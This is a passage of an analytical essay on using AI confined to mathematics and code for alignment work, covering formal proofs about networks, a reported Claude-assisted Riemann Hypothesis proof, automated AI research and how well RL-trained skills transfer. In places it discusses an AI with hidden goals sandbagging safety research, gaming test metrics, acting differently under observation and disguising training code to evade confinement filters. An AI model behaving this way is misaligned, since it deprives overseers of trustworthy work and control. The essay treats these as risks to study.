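A real network might instead copy a blend of all four numbers, dominated by the largest. A short proof has to assume the worst about the other three, and these assumptions compound across layers. If each of ten layers could double an error, the proof has to allow for a final error 1,024 times the original, even if errors usually cancel out. It might then guarantee only 60% accuracy for a network that is always right.

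Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that more accurate understanding led to stronger guarantees. They also found that the build-up of small, unexplained errors was a major obstacle. An AI that is good at both mathematics and analysing how networks work might find explanations that people would miss, and the proof checker would show how much of the network's behaviour those explanations account for.

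People would still need a statement about a large model that is worth proving and exact enough to prove. "It never deceives anyone" is not exact in the way that "it picks the largest number" is. They could ask for a proof that the model's answer never changes when someone adds "this is a test" to the prompt. That would rule out one simple way of behaving well only under observation, though the model could still recognise a test from other clues. A collection of such theorems would be very useful, but it would be hard to know when it was complete.

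### Earning money and enforcing a ban

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* proposes a way to meet Yudkowsky's challenge that does not depend on a single decisive theorem. The plan is to use a prover to earn at least $100 billion, spend the money on an international agency that watches for dangerous AI research, and win support for a ban that the agency would help enforce.

The money would come from theorems with uses in fields like finance, nuclear energy and materials science. The author thinks people have overlooked many of these uses because few know both the mathematics and the industry. By the author's figures, America's National Security Agency (NSA) costs $10 billion a year and the CIA $15 billion, so $100 billion would pay for both for four years. The prover would also help the NSA break widely used encryption and find unknown security flaws.

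Most of the difficulty lies outside mathematics. A proof that a trading strategy makes money covers only a model of the market, so investors could still lose money if the model is wrong. Breaking encryption would weaken the protections everyone else relies on, and might make governments less willing to accept the agency's authority. The author admits to having thought much less about how to stop dangerous research. The plan would also require some control over computing hardware, because individuals might one day be able to do such research at home.

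A commenter pointed out that these are two plans, one for making money and another for using it, and that a billionaire or a government could fund the second without a prover. The author agreed. Events in 2026 also suggest that money isn't the main obstacle. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public the same week its AI produced the proof. But Anthropic sells general AI, and its investors have reason to want more of it, so they are unlikely to sponsor a ban.

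### The Riemann Hypothesis as a test

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, which was Alice's example.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + ..., which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points whose real part is 1/2. If true, this limits how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a formula that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss gives about 78,627 (Datta 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*), an error of about 129. If the hypothesis is true, the error in counting the primes up to x is less than √x · ln(x) / (8π) for any x from 2,657 upwards, or about 550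 when x is a million.

Few people expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. In August, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to settle it and found a lesser result instead. On 6 October, OpenAI announced a proof of a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said he had never expected to see in his lifetime. He told Hindustan Times that the full proof was "several orders of magnitude more shocking" (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*). Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Levent Alpöge and Claude had worked on the full proof for about six weeks. thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Alpöge as saying that he chose the general approach and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

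Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Lean's main library, Mathlib, already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts had reviewed, which gave them an unusually good starting point. Two tools, one of them comparator, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this definition exactly. Dozens of people compiled his code and got the same exported proof, which several checkers then accepted.

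Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem, assuming the standard axioms of set theory are sound. This is an improvement on July, when a hostile proof got past two kernels that had no such guarantee. People still have to trust the compiler and the hardware.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the log shows that all 175,187 files passed and that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. Those theorems include a generalized version of the hypothesis for a family of similar functions. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Lean's official kernel was still rechecking the complete export on 22 November, although the communities had listed it among the successful checkers the day before. The delay matters little because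 several independent checkers had already accepted the whole proof.

This is very close to the kind of achievement that Yudkowsky described, a machine-readable proof of a theorem beyond human reach, which people can accept without an explanation. But Claude is a general AI, not the shallow prover he had in mind. The proof also did not save the world, because no part of AI safety depended on it. Yudkowsky took it as a warning and, in a post that thezvi quotes, compared it to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15%.

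### A proof that nobody understands

Alpöge admits that he doesn't understand all of the argument. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, published by The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that when he tried to produce a readable version, he got more than 250,000 pages of what he called "unreadable travesty of slop". He later apologised for a joke about that figure, according to IBTimes Australia. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

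People could still use a theorem about a neural network without knowing why it holds, as an engineer can use a bound. But researchers in agent foundations mostly want to understand what trust or a goal is so they can decide what to build. A proof that nobody can follow shows that their definition has the property they wanted, but is little help in choosing the next definition.

The gap may close quickly in this case. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already published a draft explanation of the mathematics, and Datta reports that one team cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. If that is right, reading it at 100 lines an hour would take 760 hours, compared with 85 working years for the original. Terence Tao argues, in an essay that McBurnett quotes, that mathematicians should give less credit for proving a result first and more for "proof digestion", the work of explaining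 it and finding the right proof. If AI can help with that work too, provers will be more useful to alignment theorists, but people will have to judge the explanations themselves.

### What alignment researchers have gained so far

Hindustan Times reports that mathematicians have solved hundreds of long-standing problems with AI since September. Alignment theorists report much smaller gains. In 2026 one researcher in agent foundations wrote that AI models were mainly useful as a better search engine for known facts. They could sometimes combine a few of those facts into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple, and they had made coding much faster. They were still "almost always useless" for anything novel. A colleague testing newer models said they were better at tasks the older ones already did fairly well, but hadn't reached a conclusion about their use for original theory.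 Both comments came before the Riemann proof, so they may already be out of date.

Some researchers are trying to make alignment problems easier for mathematicians to work on. The survey *Math for AI Safety* comes with a public list of more than 100 pages of open problems, written by Claude and GPT and sorted into eight research agendas. The list could supply some of the exact questions that Bob said his field lacked. But it also lets AI influence which theorems people pursue, the step Bob thought too dangerous. The risk is smaller if people choose from the list and several unrelated models contribute to it, but someone still has to judge whether solving a problem would make any AI safer.

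Others don't think such an AI would help. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a former alignment researcher says it isn't feasible to direct newcomers to the parts of the problem that matter. He thinks even three times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades wouldn't come close to a solution. If he is right, an AI that proves theorems faster would mostly speed up work on the wrong questions.

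Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, is much more optimistic. He argues that AI has become superhuman at research before it can act independently in the wider world, which leaves a period when it could do safety research for us. An AI that can work through 175,000 Lean files might also be able to work out what billions of features inside a neural network do. Snider also thinks Claude showed that it can be trusted to work alone for weeks. It didn't break into Harvard's mathematics department to look for a solution or pretend the problem was too hard, although he doubts Alpöge would have noticed if it had.

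The success shows that Claude was willing to work hard on this problem. It is weaker evidence that Claude would work as hard on alignment research, because an AI with hidden goals might have no reason to hold back on prime numbers but a strong reason to hold back on methods for detecting hidden goals. People also knew exactly what counted as success because the statement was already in Mathlib, but nobody has written a comparable statement of what it means to understand a neural network.

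A commenter on Snider's essay says that the news is excellent if alignment is about as hard as the Riemann Hypothesis. If it is much harder, or if no lasting form of alignment exists, the same AI may help developers build more powerful systems but be unable to make them safe. The commenter also says that a proof that P equals NP could transform the world by itself if it came with a practical method for finding proofs quickly. That method would also break most of today's encryption, so it might well make the world more dangerous.

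### Safety research in code

An AI confined to mathematics and code could also help by running experiments. It could write a program that looks for signs of deception inside a neural network, test the program and try to improve it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers, AI agents that do this sort of work. Anthropic scored the agents using metrics rather than proofs.

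A metric lets an AI limited to mathematics and code work on questions that nobody can state as a theorem, but a good score is much easier to get by accident or by cheating than a valid proof. Suppose an AI writes 1,000 lie detectors that guess at random, and people test each one on the same 100 statements, half of them false. An average detector gets 50 right, but the best of the 1,000 will probably get about 66 right. The AI could submit that one as a discovery without having learned anything about lies.

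People can catch this by testing the chosen detector on new statements that the AI has never seen. A detector that works only on the kinds of lies in the test is harder to catch. Researchers usually have to create those lies by telling a model to lie, and a model that lies for reasons of its own may look different inside. Testing on more lies of the same kind won't reveal the difference. People can't ask for a proof that the detector works on other kinds of lies, because they can't state that requirement exactly.

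Accepting only proofs would therefore exclude most experimental safety research. Also accepting good test scores would allow it, but people would again have to worry about the AI's motives, because the AI could deliberately produce a method that passes their tests but fails when safety depends on it.

### How likely a decisive contribution is

None of the candidate theorems yet meets Yudkowsky's challenge. The tiling theorem does not specify which goals an AI should have, and the learning guarantee depends on reliable advice. Proofs about networks seem the most promising, because each would be useful even if nobody understood it, and AI can help both to explain the networks and to write the proofs. But the proofs would have to work on networks vastly larger than those Gross and colleagues studied, and each would cover only the behaviour that someone had managed to specify.

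Kosoy's claim is more modest and more plausible, since a prover doesn't have to be decisive to be worth using. Its value depends on how long people have. Even Yudkowsky, who helped found agent foundations, has said that AI is advancing too fast for the field to have much effect. A defender of the field replied that this assumes governments will fail to slow AI down, and that if they succeed, years of theoretical work could pay off. The defender also said that general AI would probably speed up dangerous research at least as much as safety research, and so do more harm than good. Restricting the AI to chosen safety problems would answer that objection only if every developer with a comparable system did the same.

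Researchers could test with fairly little effort whether Bob or Kosoy is right about the work itself. For six months, they could write down each precise statement they want proved or disproved, give it to the best available prover, and record whether the answer changed what they did next. The list will be short if Bob is right, but if Kosoy is right, it will grow as they learn to ask better questions, and they will spend much less time waiting for answers.

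## Code as the material of AI research

A serious objection to confinement is that an AI that can write code for safety experiments can also write code for training stronger AI. Suppose a developer uses a confined AI only to write verified programs, and one of these programs makes it cheaper to train a second AI. The developer has kept to the rule, but the second AI may be more capable than the first, and nothing confines it. The first AI doesn't need bad intentions for this to happen, because the developer wants a stronger model and asks for the code.

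The strength of this objection depends on how much of AI research a machine can check, and on whether people can exclude that part without also excluding most other software.

### Which steps of AI research a machine can grade

Suppose researchers wonder whether a language model learns arithmetic better if it sees easy problems before hard ones.

| Step | In this example | Available check |
|---|---|---|
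| Idea | Put the easy problems first | Human judgement |
| Implementation | Write code that orders the problems and trains the network | Proof for the parts with a specification, tests for the rest |
| Training run | Run the code on many chips | Software that confirms the run finished and the error fell |
| Measurement | Give the trained model 1,000 new problems | Automatic score |
| Judgement | Decide whether the gain is real and what to try next | Human judgement |

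The objection is much stronger if confinement accepts test scores as well as proofs, because automatic grading can cover most of the work between the idea and the final judgement, while a proof can cover only part of the implementation.

Existing tests of AI agents as researchers divide in a similar way. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists many tests in which software scores the agent, for example on how fast it can make a small language model train, and a smaller group in which people review whole papers.

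Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separates engineering from research, which includes choosing experiments and interpreting the results. It argues that big new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI could greatly speed up progress while people still supplied all the ideas.

### Verified training code and the network it produces

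People could ask a confined AI for training code with a proof that the code is correct, but the proof would not guarantee anything about how the trained network will behave.

A network contains adjustable numbers called *weights*. Training code runs the network on an example, measures the error, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight w, which starts at 0, and should output 2 when the input is 1. The squared error is (w − 2)², and its slope at w = 0 is 2(0 − 2) = −4. With a step size of 0.1, the code changes w to 0 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.4. A proof could establish that the code follows this rule for every weight and every example, apart from rounding. But if someone had mistakenly entered the desired output as 3, the same code would move w towards 3.

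Even when the training data is correct, verified code can produce a network that follows the wrong rule. Suppose the examples teach a network to answer 1 when the input is 1 and 4 when the input is 2. Squaring the input fits both examples, but so does multiplying it by 3 and subtracting 2. For an input of 3, the first rule gives 9 and the second gives 7. The network could learn either rule. Similarly, a language model's training examples might fit both "be honest" and "be honest when somebody could check".

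To guarantee a network's behaviour, people would have to prove something about its trained weights, as Jason Gross and colleagues did for very small networks. A proof about the training code mainly helps the developer by preventing bugs that could waste an expensive training run.

Such proofs are confinement's main technique, but they might also speed up AI development. Anthropic reports that Claude now produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. If the code came with proofs, staff would have to review only the specifications, which could remove that bottleneck.

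### What automatic scoring has already sped up

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an early case of AI improving the code that trains AI. AlphaEvolve is a coding agent built on Google's Gemini models. The user gives it a problem description, a simple starting program and an *evaluator*, a program that scores each attempt. The Gemini models propose changes, the evaluator scores the new versions, and AlphaEvolve builds on the best of them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection.

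One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a *kernel* in Gemini's training code, a short routine that does one heavy calculation on a chip. This one multiplied large matrices, which are tables of numbers. AlphaEvolve made it 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up about 5% of the original training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%.

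AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in a forthcoming version of Google's AI chip, the TPU. The new circuit had to pass checks that it still computed the right results, so confinement would allow this kind of work. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dates from 1969. Anyone can check the new method with algebra, so an AI confined to mathematics alone would still help AI developers a little.

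People still had to define what counted as a good result. Google DeepMind reports that most of its mathematical experiments took only hours to set up, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts spending many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. This may be because a well-known mathematical problem often has an obvious score.

Anthropic gives each of its new models code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

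Anthropic warns that 52 is not a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. Google's engineers had presumably removed most of the inefficiencies that were easy to fix in Gemini before AlphaEvolve achieved its 1% gain. Companies with less polished code may gain far more. According to daily.dev's summary of a later Google DeepMind update, the payments company Klarna doubled its model training speed.

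### What happened when agents chose the experiments

The results are much weaker when there is no score to improve. Kirgis and colleagues took the research questions of two unpublished conference papers, so the agents couldn't have seen the answers. They gave each paper's questions to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for chips, and asked one of that paper's authors to review the result.

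One question was how to build an alarm for AI models that make predictions from tables of data, such as hospital records. The alarm should sound when new data make the model less accurate, but stay silent when the data change harmlessly. The agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after tests on artificially altered data. It spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that no such alarm could exist. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap" and scored the paper 1 out of 6. The other agent's paper, about controlling a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, scored 2, also a clear rejection.

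The agents did all the engineering, however. They repaired faulty set-ups on rented chips, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nearly all the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents struggled instead with deciding what to do next. An AI reviewer rejected every draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats when they should have started again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

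This evidence is limited because there were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had already chosen their own way to answer the question. The team also discloses that some of its members were known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

Agents have done better at designing experiments when someone else defined success. In Anthropic's work on automated alignment researchers, people chose the problem and the scoring rule, and the agents designed every experiment and beat two human researchers. This suggests that a developer who can find a good way to score results can hand much of the "idea" step to agents as well.

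Kirgis and colleagues say that AI reviews could become such a score, because the AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. But since both papers were bad, nobody knows whether these reviewers would recognise a good one.

Anthropic has also tested Claude's judgement directly. It found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model from November 2025. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be useful as a second opinion, but these results don't show that its judgement is better than a researcher's overall.

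The objection to confinement still holds, because a developer doesn't need an AI that can do everything. People can supply the ideas and judgement while the AI does the engineering.

### Whether the improvements feed on themselves

A stronger AI could help people find better training methods, which would produce a still stronger AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this loop would keep speeding up by itself, even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. In their model, this happens when

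r × p × c > 1.

- r is the percentage by which training efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. Training is more efficient when it takes less computing to reach the same level of ability.
- p is the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.
- c is the number of points AI gains when training efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7.

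Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is about 1, because training efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Based on past results, c is about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if p is greater than 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

There is almost no direct evidence about p, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI coding agents were new and their benefits unclear. Anthropic's researchers have since estimated that AI lets them produce about four times as much. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to growth of about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4), which is below the threshold. Growth of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

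The real figure for those 16 points is probably below 9%, because Anthropic thinks its staff overestimated the benefit, and because AI research also needs computing power for experiments, which a faster programmer doesn't provide. But the estimate is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each extra point has probably been rising.

The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, in which training efficiency grows tenfold each year. If research effort still triples each year, r becomes ln(10)/ln(3), or about 2.1, and the threshold falls to about 7%. The loop would already sustain itself if the 9% estimate is right. But research effort may be growing faster than it used to, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by AI coding tools had grown 100-fold in six months.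 Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not self-sustaining yet, but they don't rule it out for the near future.

They also think AI may cause "growth spurts" that later stall. One reason is Amdahl's law. As AI speeds up some parts of training, the parts it can't speed up come to take most of the time. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as with a kernel, but some of those improvements are limited. A kernel that already runs at half its chip's maximum efficiency can at most double in speed. By contrast, better methods cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

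This difference matters for confinement because proofs can cover only some improvements. If a new kernel gives the same results as the old one but runs faster, the old kernel can serve as the specification. If researchers change the training data or the network's design, they get a different network that they hope is better, and nobody can write a specification for "better". Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most progress in training methods comes from better data. If he is right, accepting only proofs would exclude most of the improvements that lead to stronger AI, whereas also accepting test scores would let them in.

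Using confined AI to speed up AI research would be a problem even if the feedback loop never became self-sustaining. If it made AI development 20% faster, stronger AI would arrive sooner and people would have less time to prepare for it.

### Three requests and three boundaries

People could respond to the objection by allowing only some kinds of code. We can compare possible boundaries by how they would treat requests for a list-sorting library, a matrix-multiplication kernel, and a *training loop*, the code that repeatedly adjusts a network's weights.

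| Boundary | Sorting library | Matrix kernel | Training loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Only code with a full specification | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, unless the specification has to cover the trained network |
| No machine-learning code | Allowed | Unclear | Forbidden, but easy to disguise |

A boundary that allows all code loses no useful software and does nothing about the objection.

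Requiring a full specification excludes most experimental safety research, as well as programs whose users can't say in advance exactly what they want, such as a hospital's screens. A sorting library is easy to specify, because its output must be in order and contain the same items as the input. A matrix multiplication kernel can also be fully specified, because each entry in the result has an exact definition. For example, multiplying the row (1, 2) by the column (3, 4) must give 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11, within a stated rounding error. The developer can then put the verified kernel into a training loop that people wrote.

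The training loop can also pass if a slow, readable version serves as its specification, as one could for the file compressor. To exclude the loop, the rule would have to require a specification for everything the program produces, including the network. No one could meet that requirement for a large language model. The kernel would still pass, but improvements of that kind can yield only limited gains.

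Excluding machine-learning code blocks less ordinary software, but it is hard to say where machine learning begins. Machine learning relies on matrix multiplication, but so do computer graphics and physics simulations. Even code for AI chips may have another purpose. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) uses Google's AI chips for a form of encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Forbidding such code would harm these other fields, but allowing it would let AI developers use it too.

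A training loop is easy to disguise. Scientists often fit a straight line to their measurements by adjusting its slope and height to reduce the error, and the same procedure can adjust the billions of weights in a neural network. A developer could ask for a general curve-fitting program without mentioning networks, then use it to train one. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it will train a network. A cautious filter could reject everything that looks similar to training code, but it would also block scientists' curve-fitting programs, lie detectors for language models and many other tools that safety researchers want.

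Using both restrictions together would close more gaps than using either alone. Each request would need a full specification and could not be for machine learning. The main remaining gap would be general-purpose code that happens to make AI training faster. The restrictions would also rule out nearly all safety research on neural networks, apart from pure mathematics.

### The boundary that Anthropic tried

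In June 2026, Anthropic placed a much narrower restriction on its new model, Claude Fable 5. The company's safety document, quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, describes limits on requests about developing frontier language models, such as requests about systems for the first and largest stage of training, software that spreads training across many chips, and the design of AI chips.

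According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*, Anthropic planned to make the model's answers to these requests less effective, for example by altering the user's prompt, instead of having it refuse. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Researchers objected that users wouldn't know when they were getting worse help, and AI Directory reports that Anthropic then agreed to make the limits visible.

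This boundary would clearly allow the sorting library. It would probably allow a student's training loop, since a small network is far from the frontier. The kernel is a harder case, because the same routine could go into a video game or a frontier company's training software.

The limits on AI research affected only a small share of traffic, but they prevented Kirgis and colleagues, who were trying to measure the risk the limits addressed, from testing Anthropic's strongest model. The limits applied to customers, while Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Such limits may slow a company's rivals without slowing the company itself.

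Anthropic's boundary depends on the scale and purpose of a project, and often neither is clear from the code. A training loop can be nearly the same for a student's network and for a much larger one, with the size entered as a setting. The amount of computation is harder to disguise, because the larger network may need millions of times as many operations. A limit on computing power, enforced with chips that count their operations, could therefore stop a large training run no matter which AI wrote the code. It would not stop developers from using better code to train a stronger model within the limit.

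## Testing whether skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended work

Confinement is much riskier if training an AI on proofs and programs also makes it better at planning, persuading people or using computers.

### Two predictions about provers

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that whether theorem-proving skills carry over to other work would depend on how the AI proves theorems. People prove them with abilities that their ancestors used for making tools and dealing with one another. In remarks collected in *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, he therefore argued that theorem proving could plausibly generalize to "chipping handaxes and manipulating humans". Human mathematicians also pursue goals, because they prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. In the same debate, he compared the problem to building a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones, since a system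 that never meets a blue car still has nearly everything it needs to drive one.

He thought a shallow prover might stay narrow and never learn to plan in a general way. Its memorized proof patterns would only suggest moves, so it would need something like AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, to direct its search.

Richard Ngo expected more separation between skills. For example, he thought an AI trained on tasks lasting hours or days might lose track of what it was doing after a week, because its training had not required it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky replied that a language model trained on passages of a few hundred tokens had worked on passages of several thousand.

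A commenter found a weakness in the handaxe argument. Evolution could not have prepared any creature for theorem proving, so an evolved creature that took up mathematics would have to reuse other abilities. Humans do mathematics this way, but an AI trained directly on proofs might not.

Critics of Vanessa Kosoy's case for better provers expected the training methods to spread to general models, even if the provers stayed narrow. One reply was that other fields have no easy way to tell right answers from wrong ones. A critic answered that strong models might themselves eventually judge reasoning in those fields.

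That prediction about methods has largely come true. Researchers used mathematics and instruction following to establish the training method now standard for coding agents, then extended it to short programs and later to long software projects, according to *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026). It is harder to show whether the skills themselves carry over.

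### How a model learns from checked answers

The method is *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*. "Verifiable" means that a program can compute the score, as when it compares an answer with the known one or runs a set of tests. A typical version works like this:

1. The model makes several attempts at one problem, say eight.
2. A program scores each attempt, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
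3. The training code compares each score with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in above-average attempts become slightly more likely and those in below-average attempts slightly less likely.
5. The model moves on to another problem.

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25. GRPO, the version that most of the studies below use, subtracts this average from each attempt's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.43. Each right attempt therefore gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, this happens in about 66% of groups.

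Partial credit helps with hard problems. Mehta and colleagues gave a program 0.25 if it passed 3 of 12 new tests, so scores within a group of attempts could differ in useful ways even when no attempt fully succeeded. A program that broke anything that had worked before got 0.

The method could build general habits because it rewards everything the model wrote in a successful attempt. Suppose the problem is to find a positive number x with x² = 2x + 15. The model tries 3, notices that 9 is not 21, goes back and finds 5. The update makes the model more likely to use this algebra again, and also more likely to check an answer and start again when the check fails. The next problem may involve triangles, where the algebra is useless but the checking still helps. Over thousands of problems, the habits that help with nearly all of them should grow strongest. These include planning ahead, and also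 persistence, because an attempt that gives up scores 0.

This resembles Soares's argument that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think. But the method can weaken a useful habit if the model scores well without that habit.

### What training on mathematics does to other skills

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement, with a reward for each correct answer. Another learned by *supervised fine-tuning*, which means imitating written solutions. A larger model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

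| Test | Before | After reinforcement | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Graduate-level science | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Medical questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Recognising made-up facts | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Both copies became much better at mathematics. The copy trained by reinforcement also improved on every other test, while the copy trained by imitation became worse at programming and much worse at following instructions. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 20 published models. Most of the models that did well at mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other tasks, but those trained by reinforcement consistently carried over more.

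Their explanation is that reinforcement changes a model less. It only makes things the model already writes more or less likely, whereas imitation pushes the model towards another model's way of writing. In a test that asked for a resignation email, reinforcement noticeably changed which words the model favoured at only 14 tokens, compared with 158 for imitation. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a proof but not in an email.

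Imitation kept the gains narrower, but only by damaging the model's other abilities. That is a poor way to confine an AI, because people still need it to follow instructions.

Huan and colleagues measured transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain inside it. The reinforced model scored about 80% for other kinds of reasoning, but the published scores give about 15% without the planning test, where its score rose to six times the original. A base model can score as low as 10.7% because it doesn't put its answers in the expected form. Almost any training that teaches it to finish with a clear answer will then produce a very large relative gain. The imitator improved just as much on the planning test, so the result is poor evidence that reinforcement on mathematics teaches planning.

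A *transfer ratio* measured in percentage points is less sensitive to low starting scores:

transfer ratio = average gain outside the training field / average gain inside it.

The reinforced model gained an average of 26.2 points on four mathematics tests and 20.8 points on four tests of other reasoning, a ratio of 0.80 between the non-mathematics and mathematics gains. Without the planning test, the non-mathematics gain falls to 9.5 points and the ratio to 0.36, which is still substantial transfer.

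### Why another study found almost the opposite

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models trained with reinforcement learning to the models they started from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the fields they were trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other fields. Results varied widely between models. One trained on mathematics gained 5.1 points in mathematics and 1.7 in other fields, while one trained on code gained 30.12 points in code and lost 23.31 elsewhere.

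Because these models had been trained differently, Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one small model, each on 40,000 problems from mathematics, code, or fields that depend on specialist knowledge. Training on mathematics helped with code, and training on code helped with mathematics, but neither helped with law, finance or medicine. Training on the specialist fields helped with both mathematics and code.

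The two studies' results may be compatible. Huan and colleagues started with a base model that had a lot to learn about working through a problem. Hu and colleagues mostly started with models that had already learned to reason or follow instructions, so those models had fewer general habits left to gain. Hu and colleagues' controlled experiment also used a model with 1.5 billion weights, about a tenth as many as Huan and colleagues' model. The outside tests differed too. Careful checking can help a model answer a science question, but it can't supply a legal rule the model has never learned. Huan and colleagues' results fit this, since the reinforced model gained 15.1 points in science and only 2.6 on medical questions.

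Smaller experiments tend to support limited transfer between similar fields. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reports that training two small models on mathematics with several forms of reinforcement learning maintained or slightly improved their scores in general reasoning and programming.

In Hu and colleagues' experiment, skills transferred to mathematics and code more easily than from them to other subjects, which is mildly reassuring for confinement. However, answering a question about law or medicine is very different from acting in the world over many steps, which people worry about more.

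### From proofs to tools and long tasks

In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model on proof exercises from mathematics textbooks. One version was given only the exercise. Another could also look through the textbook's contents, search it and read sections while it worked, although the researchers had removed the solutions. An AI judge reviewed each proof eight times against the hidden solution, and the proof counted as correct only if it passed every review.

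The researchers then tested both versions on two very different tasks. One was to answer questions by repeatedly searching a collection of documents. The other was to learn unfamiliar rules or facts from a supplied text and apply them.

| Training | Gain in proofs | Gain in searching | Gain in learning from a text | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises only | +12.9 | −1.6 | +1.4 | −0.01 |
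| Exercises with textbook tools | +28.0 | +1.7 | +2.3 | 0.07 |

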